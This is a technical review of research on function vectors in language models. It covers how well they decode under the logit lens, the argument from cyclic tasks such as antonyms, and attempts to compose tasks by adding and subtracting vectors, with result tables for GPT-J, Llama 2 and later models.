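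The gap was sometimes very large. For capital cities in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, steering reached 88.0%, while the answer was among the lens's top ten words at most 5.6% of the time at any layer. A small neural network trained to read the hidden states recovered the answer in five of the ten cases where only steering had worked. Nothing Nadaf tried recovered it in the other five.

Part of the gap may come from the scoring. On most tasks, steering counts as successful if the answer appears anywhere in five generated tokens, while the lens test covers only the next token. If the model writes "the city of" before the name, the answer counts only for steering. Nadaf also ran the main lens test on the model without the vector, so a failure may mean that the model was not computing the answer, rather than that it held the answer in an unreadable form.

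Nadaf also decoded the vectors themselves. Even the vectors for past tenses, plurals and Spanish translation, which steered with over 90% accuracy, decoded to fragments such as "deo", "aber" and "oman". On average across models, at most 3.5% of a vector's top 50 tokens were correct answers to any query in the task. The vectors decoded in 2023 gave readable plurals and past tenses, but they were a different kind of vector, so the two results may not conflict.

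Todd's vectors contain only the outputs of selected heads. Nadaf instead subtracts the average hidden state on prompts without examples from the average on prompts with them. The difference includes everything that the examples change, such as the length and layout of the prompt. Both kinds of prompt also name the task, as in "The capital of France is", so the subtraction may remove some of the task itself. The two studies also use different models. Nadaf's result shows that a vector can work well without decoding to sensible words, as Todd's French vector already suggested. Given these differences, it does not show that the readable decodings of 2023 were a mistake.

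### Tasks that run in a circle

The argument from antonyms needs no measurement of layers or words. Suppose that a fixed offset $v$ turned every word into its opposite. Then

$$\text{big} + v = \text{small} \quad\text{and}\quad \text{small} + v = \text{big}$$

Substituting one equation into the other gives $\text{big} + 2v = \text{big}$, so $v = 0$ and "big" and "small" would have the same representation. The same reasoning applies to longer cycles, such as "next day", where seven steps lead from Monday back to Monday, so $7v = 0$. Because a function vector does make the model produce antonyms, Todd and colleagues conclude that it cannot be an offset of this kind.

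The proof applies only if the vector works in both directions for the same pair. GPT-J's antonym score of 48.2% does not establish this, since a vector that always turned "big" into "small" but never "small" into "big" would score 50%. The researchers' other cyclic tests provide more evidence. They extracted vectors for the next and previous items in sequences of weekdays, months, letters and numbers, and both raised accuracy well above the unaided model's. In the GPT-J examples, the next-item vector turned "Sunday" into "Monday", "December" into "January" and "z" into "a", and the previous-item vector turned "Sunday" into "Saturday" and "January" into "December". Without a vector, GPT-J mostly repeated the query. However, the accuracy scores cover whole datasets that include ordinary counting. An offset could handle 25 of the 26 steps through the alphabet and fail only at "z", so most of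 the evidence comes from the few examples that wrap around.

The proof rules out a constant shift, but not every linear map from a word to its answer. If opposites had representations $x$ and $-x$, multiplying by $-1$ would turn each into the other. If the seven weekdays lay evenly around a circle, a rotation by one seventh of a turn would give the next day, and seven rotations would lead back to the start. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) found that language models represent weekdays and months in roughly circular arrangements.

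A circle in a model's representations does not show that the model computes by rotating around it. The same research found circles in GPT-2, which does very poorly at calendar arithmetic. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) gradually moved a weekday's representation around the circle in an early layer of Llama 3.1 8B. The model's behaviour changed little near each day and rapidly in between, as if the circle consisted of seven separate states. This is evidence against treating the circle as continuous, but it does not rule out rotation, because a rotation by exactly one day would still land on a valid state.

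Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested the limits of linear maps in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*. They conjecture that a task vector acts like a single worked example, which in their simplified transformer allows only a rank-one map, whose outputs all lie on one line. If such a map turns $x$ into $y$ and $y$ back into $x$, both must lie on that line, so $y = cx$ for some number $c$. Applying the map twice returns $x$, so $c^2 = 1$, and $y$ is either $x$ or $-x$. The only two-way swaps a rank-one map can perform are therefore copying and negation.

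The results in Llama 7B largely followed this prediction. On antonyms in both directions, the task vector scored 73%, against 83% for ordinary prompts with examples. It scored 91% at turning lowercase letters into capitals and 99% at the reverse, but only 55% when the task was to switch whichever case the letter had, compared with 100% for prompts with examples. Antonyms, the main example in the 2023 proof, may therefore be the swap that a very simple linear map handles best. Dong and colleagues used vectors like those of Hendel's group, so the result may not apply to Todd's.

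The researchers only add the function vector to a hidden state, so the vector cannot itself be a rotation or a negation, even if one of those maps produces the answer. It would instead select the map that later layers apply to the query. This is compatible with the vector being a reference to a function, and it agrees with the query-specific gains for Pretoria and Damascus.

### What the authors conclude

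Todd and colleagues conclude that the vectors "are references to functions" and that models learn representations of tasks that are more than lists of favoured words. At the end of the published abstract, they suggest more broadly that language models contain "internal abstractions of general-purpose functions". The evidence that the vectors act as triggers that depend on later processing is stronger than the evidence that the functions are "general-purpose", because the vectors in later tests depended strongly on the type of question.

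The researchers also say that function vectors are "not yet a complete accounting" of how in-context learning works, and that the vectors clarify only one level of it. Their experiments identify the signal that triggers a task, but not the components that then find the antonym or the capital. Bau was more cautious on The Cognitive Revolution, where he called function vectors one proposal for summarising a group of attention heads. He acknowledged that adding the heads together loses much of the detail about what each one does, and said he did not know whether the vectors were the right level of abstraction.

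## Adding function vectors to combine tasks

If a function vector refers to a task, then adding and subtracting vectors for simple tasks might produce a vector that refers to a more complicated task. Todd and colleagues tested this by building composed vectors and checking whether they made the model do a task that none of the original vectors referred to.

### The capital of the last country

Their main example uses a list of countries: "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France". The researchers extracted a function vector in the usual way for each of three tasks on such lists:

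- First-Copy: repeat the first item (Italy).
- First-Capital: name the capital of the first item (Rome).
- Last-Copy: repeat the last item (France).

They then combined the three to get a vector for a fourth task, naming the capital of the last item (Paris):

$$v^*_{\text{last-capital}} = v_{\text{last-copy}} + v_{\text{first-capital}} - v_{\text{first-copy}}$$

The first two vectors on the right supply "last" and "capital", but also "copy" and "first". Subtracting the First-Copy vector is meant to remove the two unwanted parts. If the four vectors are drawn as points, the step from First-Copy to First-Capital should equal the step from Last-Copy to Last-Capital. The points then form a parallelogram, so any three determine the fourth.

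This works exactly only if choosing an item and transforming it contribute separately to the vector. Suppose that the vector for position $p$ and operation $o$ is

$$v_{p,o} = c + s_p + r_o + e_{p,o}$$

Here $c$ is common to all the list tasks, $s_p$ depends only on the position, $r_o$ depends only on the operation, and $e_{p,o}$ is whatever is peculiar to that combination. Putting this into the formula gives the difference between the composed vector and the true one:

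$$v^*_{\text{last-capital}} - v_{\text{last-capital}} = e_{\text{last-copy}} + e_{\text{first-capital}} - e_{\text{first-copy}} - e_{\text{last-capital}}$$

The difference is zero if no combination has a part specific to it. Todd and his colleagues measured whether composed vectors work, not how close they are to the extracted ones, so their results test the parallelogram only indirectly.

### Results in GPT-J

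The researchers built eight composed vectors this way, each for a task involving the last item of a list. They added each vector to zero-shot prompts, which contained a list but no examples. They compared the results with those from a vector extracted directly from examples of the combined task, and with those from ordinary prompting, which gave GPT-J ten examples and no added vector.

| Task on the last item | Ten examples | Extracted vector | Composed vector |
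|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 25% | 2% | 7% |
| Capitalize | 91% | 64% | 76% |
| Country-Capital | 32% | 15% | 60% |
| English-French | 45% | 16% | 6% |
| Present-Past | 89% | 18% | 29% |
| Singular-Plural | 90% | 28% | 29% |
| Capitalize-First-Letter | 75% | 76% | 95% |
| Product-Company | 35% | 30% | 41% |

The paper describes the two capitalization tasks in nearly the same words. The vector for Capitalize-First-Letter decodes to short strings such as "CN" and "DR", so the task's answer may be just a capital letter. The Product-Company task is to name the company that sells a product.

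Unlike the main transfer scores, these percentages cover all queries, including those GPT-J gets wrong when prompted with ten examples. A vector can therefore score higher than prompting here, and the composed vector did so on three tasks.

Composition succeeded most clearly at naming the last country's capital, where the composed vector scored four times as high as the extracted one and nearly twice as high as prompting. GPT-J can therefore do this task more often than its score with examples suggests. The composed vector may do better because its components come from simpler tasks, which examples could convey more reliably. The paper's composition tables give no scores for the component tasks, so this explanation is hard to check.

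The low scores have different causes. On antonyms, GPT-J struggled even with ten examples, so there was little ability for a vector to bring out. On French, it got almost half the answers right from examples, but the composed vector lost most of the accuracy that the extracted vector had recovered. On past tenses and plurals, both vectors fell far short of prompting, but the composed one did no worse than the extracted one, so addition did not cause the shortfall.

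The experiment also lacks a useful control. A model might favour the last item of a list by default because it is nearest to the answer. A vector that only triggered the capital-city task, with no information about position, could then score well on Last-Capital. The tables do not include such a vector, or a composition in the other direction, such as First-Capital built from the other three corners.

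### Results in Llama 2

Todd and his colleagues repeated the test on the two larger Llama 2 models:

| Task on the last item | 13B: ten examples | 13B: extracted | 13B: composed | 70B: ten examples | 70B: extracted | 70B: composed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 53% | 26% | 17% | 67% | 43% | 47% |
| Capitalize | 94% | 63% | 70% | 99% | 93% | 95% |
| Country-Capital | 86% | 73% | 37% | 81% | 91% | 94% |
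| English-French | 75% | 32% | 12% | 84% | 13% | 17% |
| Present-Past | 96% | 22% | 24% | 98% | 93% | 94% |
| Singular-Plural | 89% | 43% | 53% | 98% | 69% | 69% |
| Capitalize-First-Letter | 85% | 89% | 89% | 67% | 60% | 68% |
| Product-Company | 47% | 44% | 60% | 49% | 34% | 34% |

Averaged over the eight tasks, the composed vectors scored 43% in GPT-J, 45% in the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 and 65% in the 70-billion-parameter version. The extracted vectors scored 31%, 49% and 62%. Composed vectors therefore performed about as well as extracted ones in the Llama 2 models and better in GPT-J. Both kinds scored well below prompts with ten examples, which averaged 60%, 78% and 80%.

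The averages don't show how much the capital-city results varied between models. This task was the best example of composition in GPT-J but the worst in the 13B model, where the composed vector reached 37% and the extracted one 73%. In the 70B model, the composed vector reached 94% and beat prompting with ten examples. Success with a combination in one model therefore doesn't reliably predict success with it in another.

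The 70B model provides the best evidence for the parallelogram. Its composed vectors came within four percentage points of the extracted ones on seven tasks and did eight points better on the other. French is one of the seven, but both vectors did poorly there, reaching 17% and 13%, compared with 84% when the model was given examples. Todd and colleagues note that this model's French vector also performed poorly on single words, so one of the components being added was already weak.

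Todd and colleagues write in the abstract that function vectors can be summed "to some extent" to trigger new complex tasks. On the project website, they write more confidently that the algebra "does compose task-specific information well on many tasks". The website's wording is reasonable for the 70B model, or if composed vectors are compared with extracted ones. The abstract's wording fits the results across all three models better, especially if composed vectors are compared with prompting. In the introduction, they also give antonyms as an example of a nonlinear task that composed vectors can specify, but the composed antonym vector scored only 7% in GPT-J and 17% in the 13B model.

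### Selecting a word and transforming it

Todd and his colleagues suggest that composition may depend on two separate mechanisms in the model, one that locates and extracts a word from the context and another that transforms it. A composed vector could then trigger both, because "last" and "capital" would act on different parts of the network.

This would explain why composition works at all, but not why it works for some tasks and fails for others. Translating the last word into French and naming the last country's capital both involve selecting an item and transforming it. The authors offer the explanation tentatively and do not test it by identifying the two mechanisms.

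Every combination in the paper selects a word by its position in a list and changes that word. None applies two changes in sequence, such as finding the antonym of "hot" and translating it into French to get "froid". If both changes use the same mechanism, the division of labour would no longer help.

### Chaining two transformations

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Task-driven Layerwise Additive Activation Intervention*, tried chains of this kind in Llama 3 8B. They trained their vectors instead of extracting them. For each task, they searched for the vector that made the right answers most probable on ten input-output pairs, with a penalty that pushed many of its numbers towards zero. They then added the vectors for two tasks and compared the sum with a vector trained on ten examples of the combined task. The table gives the share of answers that matched the target exactly:

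| Combined task | Sum of two vectors | Vector trained on the combination |
|---|---|---|
| Antonym, in French | 32.4% | 55.1% |
| Antonym, in German | 23.7% | 54.6% |
| Synonym, in French | 64.4% | 76.8% |
| Synonym, in German | 60.1% | 78.0% |

The antonym vector alone was right 51.4% of the time, and the French vector 79.5%. If the two steps succeeded independently, the chain would work about 41% of the time, so the sum's 32.4% is a fairly good result. However, that score varied widely between runs. A French translation of the original word would be wrong here, so both vectors must have contributed.

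The synonym scores are higher but less convincing. The synonym vector alone scored only 34.9%, so if the two steps were independent, the sum would score about 28% in French, less than half of what it achieved. This is probably because two English synonyms often share a translation, so a model that skipped the synonym step and just translated the query would often be right.

Addition gives the same result in either order, so a plain sum of function vectors contains no information about which task comes first. The order does not matter for "hot", which becomes "froid" whether the model finds the antonym or the translation first. The list tasks in the 2023 paper cannot reveal this limit either, because the capital of the last country is also the last of the countries' capitals. Order does matter in arithmetic, where adding 10 to 5 and then doubling gives 30, while doubling 5 and then adding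 10 gives 20.

### How models combine functions on their own

In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) studied chains of two functions without adding vectors. They gave models ten examples of a combined task, in the same question-and-answer layout that Todd's group used. Their 18 tasks included giving a word's antonym in another language, giving the birth year of a film's director, and adding a number and then doubling the result.

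Models often failed to combine steps that they could do separately. When Llama 3 3B could do every step of a query, it still got the combination wrong 20% to 100% of the time, depending on the task. On a sample of four tasks, this gap shrank from 72% in the smallest Llama 3 model to 39% in the largest. The gap was 18% for OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini and 49% for GPT-4o. Even good function vectors for both steps therefore do not guarantee that a model can do the steps in sequence.

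When a combination succeeded, Khandelwal and Pavlick used the logit lens to see whether the intermediate answer appeared before the final one. For antonyms in Spanish, the English antonym became prominent in the middle layers before the Spanish word did. For the birth year of a film's director, they found no sign of the director's name. Whether the intermediate answer appeared was only weakly related to accuracy. Models tended to skip it on tasks where a fixed offset led from the query's initial representation to the representation of the final answer.

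These results make antonyms and translation a favourable pair for Nguyen's experiment, since models already seem to do them one after the other. Adding vectors for "director" and "birth year" might work less well, because it would require an intermediate step that models don't normally appear to take. Neither group tested this.

### Combinations that one vector cannot express

Some combined tasks require the model to choose an operation based on the query, such as putting present-tense verbs into the past and past-tense verbs into the present. Dong and colleagues found that task vectors in Llama 7B scored 91% and 96% on the separate directions but only 33% when the task mixed the two. With ten examples in the prompt, the model scored 52% on the mixed task. English-French translation followed the same pattern, with 84% and 70% in the separate directions and 35% in the mixture.

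Their simplified transformer suggests why adding the two vectors would not solve the problem. In that model, a task vector consists of an input part $x$ and an output part $y$, and it triggers the map $W = yx^\top$, as a single worked example would. Adding two task vectors gives

$$W = (y_1 + y_2)(x_1 + x_2)^\top = y_1x_1^\top + y_2x_2^\top + y_1x_2^\top + y_2x_1^\top$$

The terms $y_1x_1^\top$ and $y_2x_2^\top$ are the two original maps. The other terms link the inputs of one task to the outputs of the other. The sum acts like a single example that mixes the two tasks, whereas two vectors at different positions in the prompt could act like two separate examples.

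Dong and colleagues inserted a task vector into Llama 13B after every example's input as well as after the query. On two-way tasks, this raised accuracy from 60.4% to 61.8% with one example in the prompt, and from 70.4% to 72.5% with four. The gains are small, and all the vectors came from the same task, so the experiment does not show that vectors for different tasks would combine better at separate positions.

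Another remedy is to make the added vector depend on the query. Jhingran (2026), in *Rules Amortize, Pairings Don't*, trained a small network to compute the vector to add for each query from a summary of the task's examples. In GPT-2-large, this gave 82% accuracy on past tenses, compared with 65% for a fixed vector trained on the same task. Extracted task vectors reached at most 10% on any task. Their low accuracy seems to reflect the small models or the set-up more than a general limit, since Dong's group obtained 91% on past tenses in Llama 7B.

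Even the more flexible method failed on new tasks. When Jhingran trained the network on three tasks and tested it on a fourth, accuracy was between 0% and 3%. The network could select among the operations it was trained on but could not construct a new one from a summary of examples. However, this test was harder than the one in the 2023 paper because the fourth task was not a combination of the other three.

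### Adding examples and adding tasks

Function vectors are also additive in a different sense. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, studied how the examples in one prompt contribute to its vector, mainly in Gemma 2 2B. They blocked the last token's attention to all but one example and the query, and extracted a vector $v_i$ for that example. They repeated this for each of the $n$ examples and fitted a weighted sum to the vector from the full prompt:

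$$v \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i v_i$$

The fit was close, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925. Adding the fitted vector to zero-shot prompts recovered most of the full vector's effect. The weights changed substantially when the researchers stopped the examples from exchanging information, so they were not fixed properties of the examples.

All of these examples demonstrate the same task, so the sum combines several pieces of evidence about one function. The 2023 composition instead combines different functions to make a new one. Additivity across examples of one task does not imply that adding vectors for different tasks will compose them, and it may even make such sums ambiguous. If the result of Wang and colleagues extended to a prompt that mixed antonym pairs with French translations, the prompt's vector would be a weighted sum of contributions from both tasks, much like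 the sum that Nguyen's group used for French antonyms. Yet the correct response to such a prompt is to perform one task or the other, not both in sequence. When Opiełka and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B a mixed prompt, the most likely continuation they report was the French for "salty" itself.

Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026) use "composed" in a different sense in *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*. They conclude that function vectors can be "composed" for finding the negation word in a sentence, meaning that a working vector can be formed from examples of that task. They did not add vectors for different tasks.

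The formula from the 2023 paper reappears in Tenenbaum and McCoy (2026), in *Linking Rapid Learning to Compositional Structure in Neural Networks*, where it applies to a network's weights instead of its hidden states. Each function in their main example generates sequences that alternate between two numbers, such as "5 42 5 42". The researchers trained copies of one network on different pairs of numbers, then combined the copies' weights:

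$$\theta_{[1,6]} \approx \theta_{[1,5]} + \theta_{[2,6]} - \theta_{[2,5]}$$

The resulting network alternated between 1 and 6 without any training on that pair. The two numbers are independent parts of the function by design, as the parallelogram requires. The arithmetic was considerably more reliable when Tenenbaum and McCoy first optimized the network's starting weights for learning such functions quickly than when they started from random weights or ordinary pre-training. Additive structure may therefore depend on how a network was trained as well as on whether the functions divide neatly into parts.
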